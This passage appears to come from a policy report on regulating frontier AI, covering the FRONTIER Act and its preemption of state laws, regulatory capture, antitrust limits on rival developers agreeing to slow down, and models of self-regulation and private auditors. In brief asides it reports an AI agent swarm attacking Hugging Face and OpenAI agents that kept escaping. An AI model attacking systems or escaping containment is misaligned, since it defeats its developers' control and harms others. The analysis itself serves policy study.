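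| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly independent audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Let an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the government, assess whether its safeguards are good enough |

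The act would close two gaps in the state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, whereas the states let developers decide what those requirements are. The verification organization would also have to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, while the Illinois audit mainly checks compliance.

The standard of adequacy is loose, though, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expected its model to save a million lives through medical research could argue that a considerable chance of disaster was acceptable.

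The verification organization would have some reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But the bill protects licensed organizations from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

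The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable if the secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, or about $3.7 billion over a year, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. A company could treat the fine as a cost of winning the race, but it would be much less tempted to violate an order if its executives might be jailed.

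Developers would get some protection in return. These orders would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised interventions like those Anthropic and OpenAI faced in the summer.

On September 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the bill's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

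Compulsory audits went beyond OpenAI's practice at the time, since it didn't announce its agreements with embedded evaluators until November. But Illinois legislators had already passed a bill requiring yearly audits from 2028. If a federal audit replaced the Illinois one, OpenAI would take on less new work than its endorsement suggested. OpenAI also supported only parts of the federal bill, which left it free to oppose the rest.

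Overall, the July text is no milder than the state laws it would replace, because it has stronger penalties, a test of adequacy and a power to stop development. But much would depend on the Under Secretary, who could write weak minimum requirements for frameworks. The July text would then prevent states from making up the difference.

### Floor or ceiling

Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law. A federal ceiling prevents states from requiring more than the federal law does, while a federal floor lets them require more and displaces only weaker state rules.

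Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that the industry would use the freeze to challenge state measures in court.

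The FRONTIER Act's own clause is narrower but has no end date. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws. Their attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties.

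Rep. Trahan's office confirms that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Because the clause uses the word "new", California might still argue in court that duties in force since January 2026 aren't new, although the sponsors clearly meant to displace them.

On November 19, Trahan announced a revision that would turn the ceiling into a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she published only a summary. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties that cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors largely without people.

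The revision is a good test of developers' motives. Suppose federal law requires 6 units of safety work and one state requires 8. If the federal law is a ceiling, every developer must do 6. If it is a floor, a developer must do 8 in that state, and probably everywhere, because a separate model for one state is rarely worth building. A developer already doing 9 loses nothing under the floor, but one doing 5 must add 3 units instead of 1. A company that supported the July text but dropped its support after the revision would seem to have mainly wanted to get rid of the state laws.

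It could also have a legitimate objection, since several sets of rules can add cost without adding safety. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, told a panel in December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. The CCIA estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the association chose the assumptions behind that figure.

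A floor also leaves courts or officials to decide which state laws are more protective, a problem that Broadband Breakfast raises. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is clearly stricter than California's 15 days. But if a state allowed 15 days and required a far more detailed report, people could reasonably disagree about whether its rule protected the public better than New York's.

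Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. Companies would then get most of the consistency they want without lower standards, and states could still respond to new dangers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, considers that ability essential because AI would change so much during the proposed three-year freeze.

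The federal government can stop a state rule without a statute, as it did with a bill Fiefia wrote. The bill had the same computing threshold and $500 million revenue threshold as California's law, and it cleared a state House committee without dissent. It then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "an unfixable bill" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Putting the heaviest duties on the largest developers did not satisfy an administration that didn't want states to regulate them.

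The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The bill had gained 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. But Obernolte hadn't agreed to Trahan's changes by December 1, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

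### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has used the phrase "moat digging" to sum up the suspicion that AI companies are doing this. A moat is investors' term for whatever protects a business from competitors.

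The suspicion has good grounds. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, and Axios notes that startups and developers of open models would find it much harder. The large developers also know more about frontier models than any official, so a regulator would probably design its tests with their help and hire some of its staff from them. Tests that suit their methods could delay a newcomer that builds AI differently.

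Private auditors could have a similar problem. If only five or six companies are large enough to need a verification organization, losing one client could ruin the organization. The FRONTIER Act requires these organizations to show that they are independent of the industry, but one without ties to AI developers may struggle to find people who understand frontier models.

If officials can stop releases, a well-connected developer could also persuade them to suspend a rival's model or overlook a fault in its own. The bill would make this harder by requiring written findings, a hearing if the affected developer asks for one, and court review of final orders. But a developer could lose its lead during even a 45-day suspension, and the courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one.

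Supporters reply that the heavy duties fall only on companies that can afford them. In a statement published by Representative Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin said the act focuses on a "handful of companies" and spares startups. A startup that spent $300 million a year on AI development for three years would stay below the $1 billion threshold and avoid the framework and audit duties. The bill would therefore not help large developers burden companies like that.

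The reply is weaker for a newcomer trying to become a frontier developer. California's framework duty starts at $500 million in annual revenue, while the federal one starts at $50 million in revenue over three years if the company has also spent $1 billion on AI. A well-funded startup with its first few customers could be subject to the federal duties while still exempt from California's.

Exemptions also weaken safety protections. Because the large tier requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that spent $5 billion on a frontier model, used it only internally and earned nothing would need neither a framework nor an audit. It would still have to report critical incidents, and the secretary could suspend its work in an emergency, but nobody outside the laboratory would routinely check its precautions before an incident or emergency occurred.

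The gap could widen, because the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep getting the same capability from less computing power. If a dangerous model eventually takes only 10²⁵ operations to train, a company could build one without falling under the act, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

Regulatory capture would raise prices and leave customers with fewer developers to choose from, but it might not make AI more dangerous. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same resources among fewer firms slows the race and lowers the risk of catastrophe. A barrier to entry could therefore improve safety even if the companies that asked for it only wanted to protect their profits. It would reduce safety if the protected companies used their influence to weaken the tests they had to pass.

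## Joint self-regulation, antitrust law and public backing

Developers could write common safety rules and agree to follow them without waiting for Congress. In the race models, a shared rule achieves far more than one company's restraint. But competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing on how hard they will compete. It binds developers just as the AI acts do, and it can forbid the cooperation needed to restrain a race.

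### How American and European law treat agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever justification the companies offer. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are another.

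Customers who win an antitrust case collect three times their losses. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, which carry fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive. A criminal case over a public safety pact seems unlikely, but a developer's lawyers will notice that these penalties are far larger than the fines in the state AI laws.

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that limit "technical development". Enforcers need no formal agreement, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes in a discussion of pricing software, because a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Unlike the American per se rule, though,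 Article 101 lets companies defend any agreement if they can show that:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. It restricts competition no more than necessary.
4. It leaves real competition in the market.

| Agreement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Low risk if the information is technical and leaves out business plans | Similar |
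| Common testing standards | Rule of reason; risky if the standard shuts out a rival | Usually acceptable if anyone can take part and nobody has to adopt the standard |
| Pacing agreement | May be illegal per se | Probably a restriction, so the companies would have to meet all four conditions |

Safety findings are the easiest information for rival developers to share under antitrust law. A developer that tells its rivals about a sequence of prompts that defeats its safeguards is acting much like a bank that warns other banks about a computer virus. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* extends the comparison to model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques, but describes talks about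 capabilities, training investment and release dates as riskier.

A single safety finding can both warn of a danger and reveal competitive information. "Our unreleased model can break into most corporate networks" is a useful warning, but it also shows rivals how far ahead the developer is. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have feared closer scrutiny if they had shared unreleased ones. If so, developers would cooperate least on the most dangerous models.

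Companies can also use a common safety standard to shut out competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the model electrical code that many local governments adopted. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, paid for them to attend its annual meeting, and won the vote by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that antitrust law applied to this conduct. Large AI developers could similarly agree on a test that suits their own models and that a newcomer with a different design can't pass.

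A standard can also limit how much safety companies provide. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, during technical talks, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. All three companies had the technology to do so. The US Justice Department had similarly accused American carmakers in 1969 of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

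In these cases, cooperation under a legal minimum displaced efforts to exceed it, and antitrust law protected those efforts. The signers of the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly about standards. If one of them proposed that none of them test for more than six weeks, the meeting would closely resemble the carmakers' talks.

### Why a pacing agreement is the hardest case

A pacing agreement restricts output on its face, since competitors would promise each other not to build or release products as quickly as they could. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and others stop work on similar models:

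| Version | Antitrust risk | Likely effect on a race |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Small |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can order pauses | Intermediate | Larger |
| Developers sign an agreement with each other | High; a court might apply the per se rule | Larger |
| A statute orders the pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Largest, if the state enforces it |

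Notices, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause credible to rivals, but they would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and show what its terms were.

A common auditor helps only partly, because one developer's failed test would still stop another's work. A recent pricing case suggests another difficulty. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived claims that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fixed room rates through shared software, although another court had earlier rejected similar claims about Las Vegas hotels. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the Atlantic City hotels allegedly fed the software current, nonpublic data and knew that their competitors did too. An auditor that collected rivals' secret test results and then told them when to stop would play a role similar to the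 software's.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the engineers couldn't defend their ban by arguing that competition was harmful.

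A decent reply to that precedent is that an engineer's clients can at least ask for references and pay more for a better engineer, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have bought anything from the developer. Felstead accepts that a court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by test results. But he doubts that a developer's chief lawyer would want to spend years in litigation to settle the question.

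European law may give developers more room to cooperate. In 1999, the European Commission approved an agreement in which washing-machine makers promised to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. The agreement reduced buyers' choice, but the Commission accepted it because it would lower electricity bills and reduce pollution. Developers could argue that their customers would also benefit from preventing an engineered pandemic, since they would be among its victims. The comparison is imperfect because a pacing agreement would hold back the best products rather than the worst.

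Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, likewise thinks that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful in the EU if they don't stop newcomers from entering or expanding. The same doesn't apply to coordination meant to limit output or protect incumbents. EU regulators don't seem eager to treat competition between AI developers as the danger. A Law360 headline reads *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, though she also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies.

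### Amodei's proposal and the reaction to it

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set off the present dispute on September 12. He argued that AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since the summer, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage if it were more capable. An extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would, he thought, let researchers greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

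1. Each frontier developer accepts embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The antitrust problem lies in the second step. The law firm Holland & Knight gives examples of such limits. Developers could agree that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass particular safety checks before further development. They could also limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The firm says a court would see a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund joint safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

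Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem, writing that the government didn't have to join the talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). This was a modest request, and such a waiver wouldn't clearly allow the companies to agree on anything. By October 7, either he or others had asked for more. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

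Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded within days. He said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He called this his personal opinion. He worried that rules would keep newcomers out while the exemption let existing companies stop competing with each other.

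People who usually disagree with Ferguson reached similar conclusions. Lina Khan, his predecessor under President Biden, said existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Even OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, and said his company had been having such talks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

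Much of this disagreement arises because the parties have different kinds of agreement in mind. Kanter and Lehane are probably right about safety findings and tests. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that developers have more room for collective work than the debate suggests. None of this establishes that rivals may legally agree to slow down, which is what Amodei most wanted and what is beneficial in the race models.

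Amodei had already answered the charge of protecting incumbents in an August post, archived by the newsletter The Code. His preferred version of pacing would slow only the very best models and let developers who are behind keep catching up, so it would hurt companies like Anthropic. If the final agreement included that limit, the charge would be considerably weaker. But the limit would also narrow the gap between the leaders and their rivals. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an informed leader takes more risks when the runner-up is close, so that danger would return when the pacing ended.

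### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. They claim the companies made subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint relies mainly on the events of September 12, when the heads of the other three companies' AI work publicly agreed with Amodei. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked governments to support a global slowdown.

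The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Altman said he agreed with the need to pace the frontier and promised embedded evaluators. As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, neither endorsed the full plan, and nobody named a speed or a date. But issuing an invitation in public doesn't make it legally safe. In 2006, the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with analysts to invite a rival to end a price war.

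Subscribers must also show that they lost something. A federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search, because the consumers offered no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. AI subscribers might likewise have to identify a better model that the alleged agreement kept from them, which would be hard if OpenAI can show that it delayed a model because its own agents kept escaping.

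If the plaintiffs succeeded, the damages could be large. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $240 a year and a court finds that a slowdown made the service worth 5% less. The subscribers would have lost $120 million a year, and the companies would owe triple that, or $360 million, for each year. Lawyers can use figures like these to scare a board even if they think the case is weak.

The plaintiffs accept in their complaint that any developer may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Under their theory, developers can lawfully slow down either alone, which barely works when there are several rivals, or through legislation. This gives a developer that sincerely wants a slower race an extra reason to lobby for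 a binding law.

Amodei has moved in that direction. In September he still wanted companies to set standards together while legislators worked, because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. If a statute sets the speed limit, the companies don't have to agree on it among themselves.

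### What the exemptions cover and what a statute would add

Developers already have some legal protection for working together, but it runs out before a pacing agreement.

| Tool | What it covers | What protection it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Whatever the agencies describe | Tells companies when federal enforcers are unlikely to sue; doesn't bind courts or states |
| Business review letter | One proposal submitted to the Justice Department | The department states its intentions on that proposal |
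| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, testing and exchange of research results, but not limits on output | Rule of reason; single instead of triple damages |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exchange of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | Exemption from the antitrust laws |

Stanley Woodward, who is in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told developers in September that anyone with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance. That would help, because companies have had little guidance since December 2024, when the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In mid-November, lawyers in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still arguing over whether safety cooperation needed anything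 more than existing law.

Guidance can't stop a private lawsuit. Mondaq's article notes that private litigants might challenge safety cooperation even if federal enforcers respected it. State attorneys general can also sue. In the subscriber example, a joint research programme under the 1993 research act would face damages of $120 million a year instead of $360 million. An agreement to delay releases would not get this reduction, because the act doesn't cover limits on output.

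Congress could fill that gap in several ways. Felstead suggests amending the research act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. For example, a newly discovered dangerous capability could trigger a pause, but a general concern that the market is moving too fast could not. Congress could also create an exemption for AI safety information, modeled on the one for cybersecurity. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a duty to stop development when a model crosses a specified threshold.

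An antitrust exemption permits developers to cooperate but lets any of them refuse, whereas a legal duty removes that choice. Under a duty, public officials also set the threshold, which reduces the risk that companies will set it to suit themselves. But officials may set it badly, and they can't change a statute as quickly as developers can change an agreement.

Lawmakers don't seem eager to provide either antitrust relief or public backing for joint self-regulation. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that legislators, regulators and smaller technology companies are resisting a waiver because they fear it would strengthen the largest developers.

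### When industry self-regulation has worked

Suppose Congress did let developers regulate themselves. Other industries have tried this, and the results depend a great deal on who was watching.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a warning about self-regulation without enforcement. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. By the end of the decade, the American manufacturers' association had created the programme, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt. The association didn't require outside inspections and had not expelled anyone for ignoring the codes.

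Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using government records of toxic releases from about 3,600 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business. By this measure, members of the programme improved more slowly than other companies. Companies with dirtier plants had also been more likely to join, perhaps because membership gave them the same good name as cleaner rivals.

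Because members and non-members differed from the start, that comparison can't fully isolate the effect of Responsible Care. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of 3,278 plants and got an even worse result. Plants in the programme released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it. But in a companion study of industrial accidents, they found that the programme cut accidents by about two-thirds.

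A possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, self-regulation may work better for AI failures that also hurt the developer, such as agents damaging the company's systems, than for failures that hurt only other people.

American nuclear operators appear to have done much better. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to all the chief executives together, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

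Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributed much of its strength to the industry's shared fear that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor. He also stressed the role of the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose help INPO needed at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting much change. In 1987, the commission shut the plant after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO then condemned the company's leadership to other nuclear utilities, and senior executives soon left.

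INPO is weaker evidence than Responsible Care in one respect, because every operator joined, so members cannot be compared with non-members. Stricter government rules also arrived in the same years, which makes INPO's own effect harder to isolate. Most operators were regional monopolies at the time, so a utility in Pennsylvania lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, sell to the same businesses. AI developers do share a reputation, which is why an attack by one company's agents alarmed the whole industry, but a developer can also profit from a rival's accident if customers switch.

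Finance has the strongest public backing of these examples. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American stockbroking firms, and industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. A firm that wants to trade securities with the public has to join, and FINRA can fine it or expel it from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

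*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes the same structure for frontier AI. Congress would make membership in the Frontier Model Forum compulsory and create an agency to supervise it. The Forum would write the rules, which could include minimum testing periods before release. Rivals that privately agreed on such a period would risk an antitrust suit, but a body acting under a statute could lawfully impose one. The result would be a form of pacing under rules drafted largely by the companies’ technical staff.

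Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body also borrows from FINRA, but its reviews would be voluntary at first, while FINRA's model depends on compulsory membership. A developer in a hurry could skip a review, and unless a statute backed it, the body couldn't set a common pace for the others without antitrust risk.

FINRA's history also gives some reason for caution. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, so investors paid too much. FINRA's predecessor, the dealers' own association, was supposed to supervise them. The SEC later required more outsiders on the association's board. A 2019 study by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had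 records of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as other advisers to offend.

An AI version would have perhaps a dozen members instead of thousands. Thomas thinks this would make them easier to watch, and that compliance costs would hardly deter newcomers who already need billions of dollars for computing. But a dozen companies can collude tacitly far more easily than 3,000, and each would have a seat on the board, so the independent directors and the supervising agency would have to be strong.

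In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel provide more direct evidence that public enforcement makes private commitments effective. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and checked which of the plants that had formally committed to policing their own compliance then improved.

Plants were more likely to keep the commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment and if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it. So a regulator can strengthen a promise by inspecting often, but a promise it extracts with a threat may be empty. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

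These results suggest that law and private effort add to each other's effect when inspectors are active, and that the developers most in need of reform would benefit least from being trusted. They also count against the White House Accord, because no public inspector checks whether its signers keep their promises. The comparison has limits, since air inspectors can measure chimney emissions but nobody has an equally reliable instrument for frontier models.

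### Private regulators that compete for business

Another approach tries to use competition to improve the regulators themselves. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works like this:

1. The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as an upper limit on the chance of a serious accident.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
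3. Each AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to make AI safe. One might use automated monitoring and another on-site inspectors. These regulators could pay market salaries and change their methods within weeks. Officials would need to know what result they wanted, but not how to achieve it.

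Officials also need to know whether their target has been met. Thomas objects that they would have to develop and run their own tests to check the auditors' work, duplicating it. For catastrophes, they can't just wait and count how many occur. Suppose the target is a one in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, and a bad regulator allows one in 1,000. After ten years, there is still a 99% chance that no disaster has happened and the bad regulator's record looks as good as any other.

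A developer choosing between regulators may prefer the one that requires the least. Similar competition among credit rating agencies did great damage. These agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s bond sellers have paid for most of the grades. A bank that disliked one agency's opinion of its mortgage securities could go to another. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

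More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The two older agencies gave higher grades, and their grades predicted less well which companies would default. An agency with less reputation to protect, or less profit from protecting it, had less reason to give a client a low grade.

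California legislators have worked on two bills about private AI auditors. Under SB 813, as Thomas described it in April 2026 while it was pending, a state commission would set standards and license independent verification organizations. Developers could choose to have one of these organizations check their models in return for some protection from lawsuits. The protection might attract developers who would not otherwise volunteer, but it also gives them a reason to choose a lenient verifier, because the protection is the same whichever one they use. The commission would have to use its standards and licensing power to prevent lenient verification.

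The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and collect reports of misconduct. The register would not show whether an audit was good, but it would make it harder for an auditor that loses its reputation with one client to start afresh with another.

Thomas also discusses a proposal that would make developers responsible for each other. They would join a private governing body in return for protection from lawsuits, and if the body lost its certificate because of one member's failure, all the members would lose their protection. This resembles the shared fear that held INPO together. The proposal would work poorly for a body with one or two members, because nobody would be there to pressure them.

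How the government pays private regulators also matters. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han model companies and private regulators that copy whatever strategy earns most. They warn against paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Companies learn which regulators are thorough and behave well under them, so the thorough regulators catch nobody and earn nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator unless the government discovers that it missed unsafe conduct it should have caught.

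In an example with invented numbers, a thorough audit costs $2 million more than a lax one, and a developer is careful only if its auditor is thorough. The bounty is $10 million. Under the other scheme, the auditor gets $5 million but loses it if the government discovers a missed violation, which happens in 60% of cases.

| Auditor | Developer's conduct | Auditor earns with a bounty | Auditor earns with the conditional payment |
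|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Careful | −$2 million | $3 million |
| Lax | Careless | $0 | $2 million on average |

The auditor does better by being lax under the bounty, however large it is, because it never collects one. Under the conditional payment it does better by being thorough, unless the government discovers fewer than 40% of missed violations. The government therefore still needs inspectors who can catch a lax auditor fairly often, though they don't have to repeat every audit.

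A large field experiment supports changing who chooses and pays the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group among 473 factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more.

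Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show which change mattered most. It is also easier to repeat a measurement on a chimney than on an AI model, and two competent evaluators may disagree about what an AI test result means.

Randomly assigning auditors to developers would be simple with only a handful of frontier developers, provided that several qualified auditors existed. So far, legislators have mostly not required it. Illinois forbids a developer to tie an auditor's pay to the audit's result, but the developer still pays the auditor. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would also have each large developer hire at least one independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.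 An evaluator that wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did in 2006.

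## When some rivals are outside the rule

Licensed auditors and legal limits on development speed work best when every serious competitor has to take part, but no government can compel them all. A national rule slows the developers that obey it, which are probably the more careful ones. Customers, researchers and investment can then move to a foreign developer, or to one that ignores the law. If that developer builds the most powerful system first, its safeguards matter most, and the country that regulated has lost its influence over the technology without making anyone safer.

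Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the policy that follows from this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". He rejects the policy, which he says depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that safety rules slow developers considerably, and that the extra speed makes a country more secure than the rules would have.

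### Four developers under a cap and one outside it

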